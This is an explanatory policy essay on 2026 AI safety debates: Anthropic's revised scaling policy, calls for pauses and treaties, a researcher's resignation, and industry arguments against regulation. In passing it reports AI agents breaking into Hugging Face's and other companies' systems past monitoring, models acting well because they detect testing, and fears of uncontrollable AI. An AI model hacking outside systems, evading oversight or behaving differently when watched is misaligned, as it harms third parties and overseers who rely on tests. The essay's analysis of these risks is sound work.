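Until February 2026, the policy contained a firmer rule that applied whether or not anyone else paused development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original wording was plainer, saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if model development outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures, according to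 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that rule on 24 February. Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

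This leaves out a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has a model that can do its researchers' jobs but can't yet show that the model is safe, while a rival three months behind has weak safeguards. The old policy required Anthropic to stop, but the new one lets it continue if its leaders publish their reasons and, where they rely heavily on the rival's weakness, the board and trustees agree. In April Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it may still choose to stop, though any company can do that without a policy (Anthropic, 2026).

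Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. One was that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. This evidence gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

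Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and Washington was more interested in competitiveness. The strictest safeguards seemed impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for future models, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

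These reasons rest on an argument about rivals. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced this situation.

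Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, one reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, which included a promise to delay development "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others don't delay".

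Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's own theory is that rivals will copy its good practices because it has shown that they are practical. If so, rivals can also learn from its retreat that a promise to pause is impractical.

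Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader was willing to give him credit but first wanted to see where he had called it empty beforehand.

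The critics have the better case on what Anthropic promised. Anthropic was allowed to revise its promise, but it still made one, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, also describes the first version of the policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's point about rivals is more persuasive, because pausing alone might leave the least careful companies in front. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It hoped then that governments would step in before the promise became too hard to keep, and by 2026 it had largely stopped counting on that.

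### Unhelpfulness as a cost

Anthropic accepts some harm in everyday use as well. It trains Claude on a *constitution*, a document describing the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. Amodei says the document mostly gives principles and the reasons for them, rather than a long list of rules such as "Don't help the user hotwire a car". It also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

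In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic told Claude that excessive caution is a real risk too, and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when it is the right choice. It suggested that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the answer that would work best for the whole group. Claude should refuse if the possible harm is extreme, even if only one sender in a million is dangerous, but it may help if the harm is minor or the benefit is large, even if many senders have bad intentions. For example, Anthropic accepts that an explanation of how locks are picked will reach an occasional burglar, because it is also useful to novelists, hobbyists and people locked out of their homes.

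This is very close to Altman's case for bounded risks. Both companies offer the public a general tool that they know some people will misuse, and both bar it from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Each also lets its competitors' behaviour affect its own standards.

Altman and Amodei sound further apart on catastrophic risk. Altman says society should refuse it, while Anthropic's policy is to consider whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. In practice, neither company waits for the risk to reach zero, and each company's leaders decide how much is acceptable. Both men also fear concentrated power. Altman wants to prevent it mainly by giving many people access to AI, while Amodei relies more on legal limits and close scrutiny of companies like his own.

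## The stricter safety camp's case: stop or cap development

The stricter safety camp thinks nobody can yet judge how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people. Its members agree more about the danger than about how to respond to it.

### What they ask for

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants a pause followed by an international slowdown. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) set out the plan the day after Amodei's November essay appeared. Developers would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate the slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed set on racing to superintelligence regardless, developers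 would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 has a narrower target. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised it, after calling in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under such a ban, companies could still sell today's chatbots or build a better program for reading medical scans. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the statement, and so did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Its brevity probably helped it attract such different people. It doesn't explain who would enforce the ban, or how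 anyone would know that a model in training was about to become superintelligent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to answer both questions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, gave their view of superintelligence in the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't think developers can tell in advance which training run will produce the fatal system, so they want everyone to stop well short of it. In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training worldwide.

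The mildest demand is a slowdown lasting many years. Lifland considers this the minimum needed to make the risk very small. He therefore supports several of the laws Amodei proposed, including mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous training, but thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short.

### The argument they share

These demands rest on four claims. The best supported is that nobody knows how to *align* an AI system smarter than people, or make it reliably pursue what people intend. Some of the strongest testimony comes from Anthropic's own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to *Anthropic researcher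 resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

Testing may not reveal the problem either. Models often detect that they are being tested, and if a model behaves well for that reason, researchers learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work will also be enough for much stronger ones.

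The camp also argues that a failure may be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers normally learn from their mistakes, but that a system able to overpower people would leave nobody able to try again. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström likewise expects a point after which Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Amodei takes a milder version of this risk seriously. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over "the entire internet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected it to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

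It is much less certain how long the missing research will take. Lifland thinks it needs many years, and doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing "with high confidence" how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI does much of the research. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, "could greatly reduce the risk". They may both be right, since a risk can fall a lot and still be far too high. But in November Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which does conflict with Lifland's view. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence before, so neither has a past project on which to base an estimate.

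Lifland's last claim is that the American lead over China is "nowhere near" long enough. If the research takes ten years and the lead is one year, the United States can't finish the research in time by slowing down on its own. It has to persuade China to slow down as well, or build the system before it knows how to do that safely. Someone who expects the research to take a year can accept everything else in the argument and still think a national slowdown might be enough. Much of the dispute between Amodei and the AI Futures Project therefore depends on how long the research will take, which neither of them can say.

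### Driving in fog

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that slowing AI development is not enough. A profile in the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet, excerpted by Häggström (2026) in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, describes him as one of the few people in Scandinavia who have worked on the threat from AI for so long. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where its edge is. In this analogy, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50. "You need to stop the car!" Häggström writes. After reading the details in Amodei's November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

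Slowing AI development helps if developers can tell when they are nearing the level of capability at which people can no longer stop an AI system. If they can't tell, they will still pass that level, only later, like a driver who slows down in fog but still goes over a cliff. Developers have no way to measure how close they are, and their existing tests can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

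But researchers can come to understand the dangers better. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Slowing down to study them would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, slower development is safer as long as researchers work out where the dangers lie before developers reach them.

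The camp can reply that researchers could study those same models during a halt, without training stronger ones. This seems right for now, especially if there is as much to learn from existing models as Amodei says. It would become less convincing if the worst faults appeared only in stronger models, because a long halt would eventually leave researchers with little to study. But those faults would also make it dangerous to continue development.

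Häggström's analogy also has only one car, so it leaves out competitors. If another company builds a system that escapes human control, that system can kill the people who stopped too. He still thinks Anthropic should stop. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, without waiting for guarantees from competitors.

Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it this autumn. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for it. If a company stopped alone, the direct benefit might last only until its rivals caught up. Much of the case for SURA therefore depends on raising awareness, and on whether a leading developer that gave up its business would shock governments into acting.

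### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years on *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, nearly all of that time at OpenAI. A reporter who interviewed him said on the public television station TPT that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He stayed four months and left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI.

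Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the posts, reports that he said the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company should not decide by itself to begin the final stage of the race.

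According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is done under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

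Anthropic officially answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is a poor answer to a complaint about racing, because since February it has let Anthropic carry on in a close race with a careless rival.

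Several of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marks, speaking in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees were more concerned. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution". He had endorsed voluntary slowdowns and binding rules in a blog post two days before the resignation. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo points out that he and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Amodei's first essay on pacing, published the day before that interview, did not propose a halt.

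Others thought the alarm was misplaced. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the atmosphere inside the companies for making people believe it. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, did see good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks, but objected that people were repeating Coxon's warning as if it were a date, when Coxon had written "could". Even if dangerous capabilities arrive by 2030, it takes separate arguments to show that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone.

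Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* for the Associated Press. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that a very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive this time, and adds that a warning can spread like this whether or not it is true.

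The resignation is good evidence of what people at these companies believe, because colleagues with every reason to keep quiet confirmed it. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, since Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate and Coxon worked on making models more capable, not on aligning them. The worry extends beyond the two companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

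### The cost of waiting

Amodei's objection to a halt is partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If so, a ten-year pause would lead to a great many preventable deaths, which would be as real as those from an AI disaster.

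The camp replies that a pause would only delay the cures AI might bring, whereas extinction would rule them out forever. How long a delay this justifies depends on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose that AI would prevent every one of those deaths, and that a pause would remove the whole risk of extinction. At Hubinger's 10%, the pause would save 800 million lives on average, which would justify a delay of about 13 years. At 1%, it would justify about 16 months. Both assumptions are far too generous, the first because it exaggerates the harm of delay and the second because it exaggerates the benefit. The calculation also leaves out future generations, whom many in the camp consider the most important part. Still, it helps explain how people who disagree about the probability can both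 sincerely want to save lives.

### China

The most common reply to proposals for a halt, which Amodei also makes, is that China would continue developing AI. The technology investor David Sacks made a similar point in August about a proposed AI regulator, saying that China "will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune (2026).

Lifland's plan already allows for this, since developers would start again if China refused a deal. The plan would then be much like Amodei's, with the democracies going as slowly as their lead allows. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, so he and Lifland mostly disagree about whether to stop before the talks or keep building during them. Lifland thinks stopping first would show China that the United States is serious. But China might draw out the talks while it caught up, and the United States would then have lost much of the lead it needed for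 a careful slowdown. Stopping first makes most sense if Chinese leaders also fear superintelligence and are racing mainly because they expect the Americans to race.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Even if China were willing to stop, it would want proof that American companies had stopped, and the Americans would want the same proof from China. Amodei says that any global agreement has to take the difficulty of verification seriously. For pacing in general, he relies on embedded evaluators. This works when a company lets them in, but rival governments may not want each other's inspectors inside their most secret laboratories.

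MIRI's draft treaty, which Lifland mentions as one possible deal, relies mainly on counting chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and the data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would track these chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to put it in a monitored facility. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, which is less than the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing AI that inspectors considered safe.

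Critics often underrate this as an answer to the claim that nobody could enforce a halt, at least for large training runs. It works less well against better algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on operations would allow stronger models each year. MIRI would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but a few people with a better algorithm are much harder to detect than a data centre. In November 2025, its researchers wrote that they believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. AI systems have since become far better at AI research, so a small, legal cluster could now do more to undermine the treaty.

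MIRI's researchers also admitted that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. There has been some movement since then. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Enforcing MIRI's treaty would require more than a hotline, because both governments would have to let inspectors count their chips.

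## The case for lighter rules, and where other developers stand

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the AI industry needs neither new laws nor a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also rejects a coordinated slowdown. Both men think OpenAI and Anthropic, which the stricter camp finds too lax, ask for too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, says the two companies stand to profit from the rules they want.

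### Competition and liability

On 15 September 2026, days after Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, Zuckerberg replied on X without naming him. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, so developers already have a strong incentive to fix them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He concluded that each company should move at whatever pace lets it train its models safely, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

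His example was Meta's own Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. He doesn't oppose testing by independent bodies. According to 정 (2026), in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, a Korean report that draws on the Financial Times, he rejects a single pace and a single set of rules for the whole industry.

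This approach has the advantage that no government has to know in advance which safeguards work. A regulator might spend two years writing a rule and find that nobody uses the models it covers by the time it takes effect, while a company losing customers to a safer rival has a reason to change at once.

But customers are much more likely to punish a developer when its model fails them than when it harms someone else. A fraudster, for example, wants an agent that does exactly what he asks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they harmed another company and gave few ChatGPT subscribers a reason to cancel.

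Liability is meant to protect such outsiders, and it works if the victim can trace the damage to a company, prove it in court and collect the money. A hospital that loses its records to a runaway agent might be able to do all three. But no company can pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company worth $1 trillion no more reason to prevent $10 trillion of damage than to prevent $1 trillion. And if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore good for many bounded risks but weak for catastrophic risks, which are the main reason Amodei wants a slowdown.

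The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes wait without being told to, but it is weaker evidence of how companies handle dangers that customers never see. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's models hacked another company that same summer.

Despite their quarrel, Zuckerberg is fairly close to Amodei on one point. He thinks companies should spend the "significant majority" of their computing power on serving people, and should not race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Like Amodei, he is asking for restraint, though each company would have to restrain itself.

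### The case for open models

Zuckerberg gave his wider view in an August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he is "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss. He proposes making "balance of power" the foundation of safety (quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). He argues that if everyone has strong AI, people and institutions with competing interests will keep one another in check.

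Open-weight models fit this view well. When a university has its own copy of a model, the developer can't raise the price, read the conversations or switch it off. Outside researchers can also study the model's inner workings and test it for as long as they like, whereas with a closed model they depend on the access the developer grants. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future doesn't admire Zuckerberg but agrees with him about openness. Lane told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open AI models helps protect voting and benefits systems against AI that can hack them.

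Altman also fears centralised control but keeps OpenAI's strongest models closed. Zuckerberg goes further to counter it by opening some of Meta's models. In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, and promised to do the same for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Axios called them the largest open American models.

The drawback is that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. OpenAI can quickly tighten its safeguards if fraudsters find a way around them. Meta can do that only for the copies it runs on its own computers, and people who download a model can remove the safeguards altogether.

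How much this matters depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. In cybersecurity they often can, because a bank with the same model as the thieves can look for the same holes and close them. Defence is much harder in biology. If one person uses a model to make a contagious pathogen, everyone else still has to produce and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads, even if they have the same model. A balance of power offers some protection against an ambitious government or company, but very little against a person who doesn't care about retaliation.

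Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had a more basic objection. He pointed to at least three recent cases in which AI models hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. As an internal check, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

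He also argued that delay is dangerous because technology leads are now measured in weeks, so a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead. A short lead makes delay riskier, but it also means that foreign developers will soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American companies build.

### Huang's objection to a general slowdown

Huang made his case at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, on the same day as Zuckerberg's post. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

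This argument has some force against an industry-wide slowdown. If one company's agents escape from their test environment, it isn't obvious why another company should stop improving a program that reads medical scans. A pause at the company with the problem has much smaller downsides.

But a company can only pause over a danger it has noticed. Under Huang's rule, OpenAI would have kept running until the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gaps in its monitoring. Amodei, who spoke earlier at the same conference, suggested that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own records, since none of them is likely to be perfect. He also thought a slowdown would cost less than people fear, because companies are getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the value existing AI could give them.

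Three days later Huang told CBS News that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was 0%. He wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, whatever anyone else did, but said it would never ship a product before it was ready. Weeks earlier he had sounded more cautious. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that he had told companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, and that he had declined to call fears about AI a hoax when Trump phoned him on stage and used the word.

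Huang's complaint that predictions of extinction are not grounded in science is fair, since nobody can measure the chance. But an estimate of zero isn't grounded in science either, for the same reason. Huang's answer also covers only the years up to 2030 and leaves out disasters short of the end of the world.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. One form is a rule that only large companies can afford to follow. Suppose a law required a $10 million audit before each release. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in that much in under an hour and a half, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank couldn't release anything.

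Sacks has accused Anthropic of wanting such rules. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also blamed Anthropic for much of the states' rush to regulate AI.

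When OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump's former AI czar told them to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Like Zuckerberg, he would rather rely on product liability than have the government approve models. He also told CBS that safety was up to the developers and that the public alarm was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

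His challenge deserves an answer, because either company could slow down tomorrow. Both would answer that a company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. That is a reasonable argument for a common rule, but it doesn't explain why these two companies should help write it.

Some people who want strict rules share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, a column in the left-wing New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thinks the leading companies are "creating a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026).

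Whether the rules would keep out competitors depends on whom they cover. Under Anthropic's proposals, which cover only frontier models, a start-up that builds a product on top of Claude or ChatGPT would face no audit. A start-up that wanted to train its own frontier model would face one, but it would already need enormous sums for chips, so another $10 million would hardly stop it. Developers of open models have more to fear. If a law made developers responsible for how people use a model after release, OpenAI could comply by monitoring its users, but a company that had given its model away could not. The charge is most convincing against rules that assume the developer keeps control of its model, and much less so against rules on testing before release.

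### What the companies spend on lobbying

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly twice as much as in the same period of 2025, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much (Taffe, 2026, *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying*). Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025.

Meta spent more than twice as much on lobbying in the first half of the year as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though it also lobbies on matters such as children's safety online. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, and Axios, in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), reported another $5.99 million in the second. Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, slightly more than OpenAI. The AI industry has committed far more to elections, at least $265 million through super PACs,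 political committees that can raise and spend without limit, according to Quartz (2026).

The lobbying totals show that OpenAI and Anthropic want influence, but not why. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, while OpenAI's filings listed copyright, cloud computing and privacy. Some of the work was probably self-defence, since in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to take models offline. Taffe writes that the leading AI companies are trying to limit unfriendly regulation as well as to shape the rules. This makes the simplest version of Sacks's charge less plausible, because a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would welcome heavy rules. The companies may still want to choose which rules they get.

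When the Associated Press asked both companies about their motives, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, mentioned the recent pause in training its most advanced models and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's answer is better, because the pause delayed its work, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would also call for regulation.

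### What Meta and Nvidia stand to gain

The opponents of regulation have business interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when companies build more AI, so a slowdown would threaten its main business, and Meta is one of its important customers. Meta wants other developers to build on its open models. It also trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for years, and strict rules would have made it harder to catch up. In his essay, Zuckerberg defends *distillation*, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is a cheap way to catch up. Lane, who supports open models, said that if everyone used Meta's AI, only Meta would benefit.

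Both men also have influence in Washington. The political reform group Issue One notes in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Zuckerberg and Huang sit on a White House advisory council. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) adds that Zuckerberg wrote the safety statement that AI company heads signed at the White House in September. Sacks's concern about capture would apply to Meta too, if helping to write the rules is a sign of it.

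Yank-Jacobs also notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, which is awkward for a critic of concentration. He worries more about competition. Meta's newest model, released in October, ranks among the most capable, so Meta can now pressure more careful rivals. Anthropic's Race to the Top depends on rivals copying its good practices, but they could equally copy Meta's speed.

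### Google, Microsoft and Musk

Google is closer to OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has set levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The 2025 version also covers models that could manipulate people on a large scale, a danger OpenAI leaves to other rules. Google DeepMind has been discussing common safety standards and outside evaluation with OpenAI and Anthropic, 정 reports. One idea is a body like FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The industry would pay for it, and its experts would assess high-risk models. OpenAI says it has also talked to Google and Anthropic about pausing development.

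Elon Musk wants the slowdown but is wary of the joint body. He said "Dario is right" about Amodei's proposal, but he doesn't want the largest AI companies to lead in writing the industry's rules. He has personal reasons for distrust because he co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and has since sued it. He also runs a competitor. His concern is still sound, because examiners paid by the companies they examine may hesitate to fail them.

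Microsoft has said the most about how a model should behave. In September it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability. Models must accept shutdown, and a model that can finish a task only by working around the rules must let the task fail. These priorities are stricter than Huang's, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

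In the table below, a dash means that the developer's position is unclear.

| Developer | Accepted harm | Access | Regulation | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounded misuse, but no catastrophic risk | Wide, mostly to models it runs itself | Supports outside testing and some laws | Supports slowing down |
| Anthropic | Minor misuse; some catastrophic risk if the benefits justify it | Public products with filters and access controls | Wants laws for frontier models | Slow down, without a halt |
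| Google | Stronger capabilities only with stronger safeguards | Keeps its strongest models closed | Supports common standards and outside evaluation | Has discussed a pause with rivals |
| Microsoft | Failed tasks, but no loss of human control | — | — | — |
| Meta | Leaves customers and courts to limit harm | Wide, including some open models | Accepts outside evaluation; opposes industry-wide rules | Each company chooses its own |
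| SpaceXAI (Musk) | — | — | Wary of a joint industry body | Supports slowing down |
| Nvidia | Puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero | — | Sees no need for new laws | As fast as possible, pausing only unsafe products |

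## Which harms may be accepted in exchange for benefits

OpenAI, Anthropic and the stricter safety camp all accept some harm from AI in exchange for its benefits. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let people go on using today's chatbots, and some would use them to write scam letters. The three disagree about what to do when one of the possible harms is a catastrophe.

### An example with invented numbers

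Suppose that releasing a model brings 1,000 units of benefit and 10 units of bounded harm, mostly scams. There is also a chance *p* that the release leads to a catastrophe that does 1,000,000 units of harm. These numbers are invented. The average net benefit is 1,000 − 10 − 1,000,000 × *p* units, so the release does more good than harm on average only if *p* is below 990/1,000,000, or about 0.1%.

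| Chance of catastrophe per release | Average value of one release | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +890 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | −10 | 4.9% |
| 1% | −9,010 | 39.5% |

Whether to release the model depends almost entirely on *p*. Doubling the damage from scams would only move the break-even point from 0.099% to 0.098%. The example already assumes, as Altman claims, that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI (100 to 1), but that ratio isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

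The last column matters because companies decide on one model at a time. A risk of 1 in 1,000 may look tolerable for a single release, but over fifty releases the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 20. This calculation assumes that the risk is the same for each release and independent of the others. A safeguard that worked on one model may well work on the next, which would lower the total risk, but each new model is also more capable, which would raise it.

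### Where the sides part

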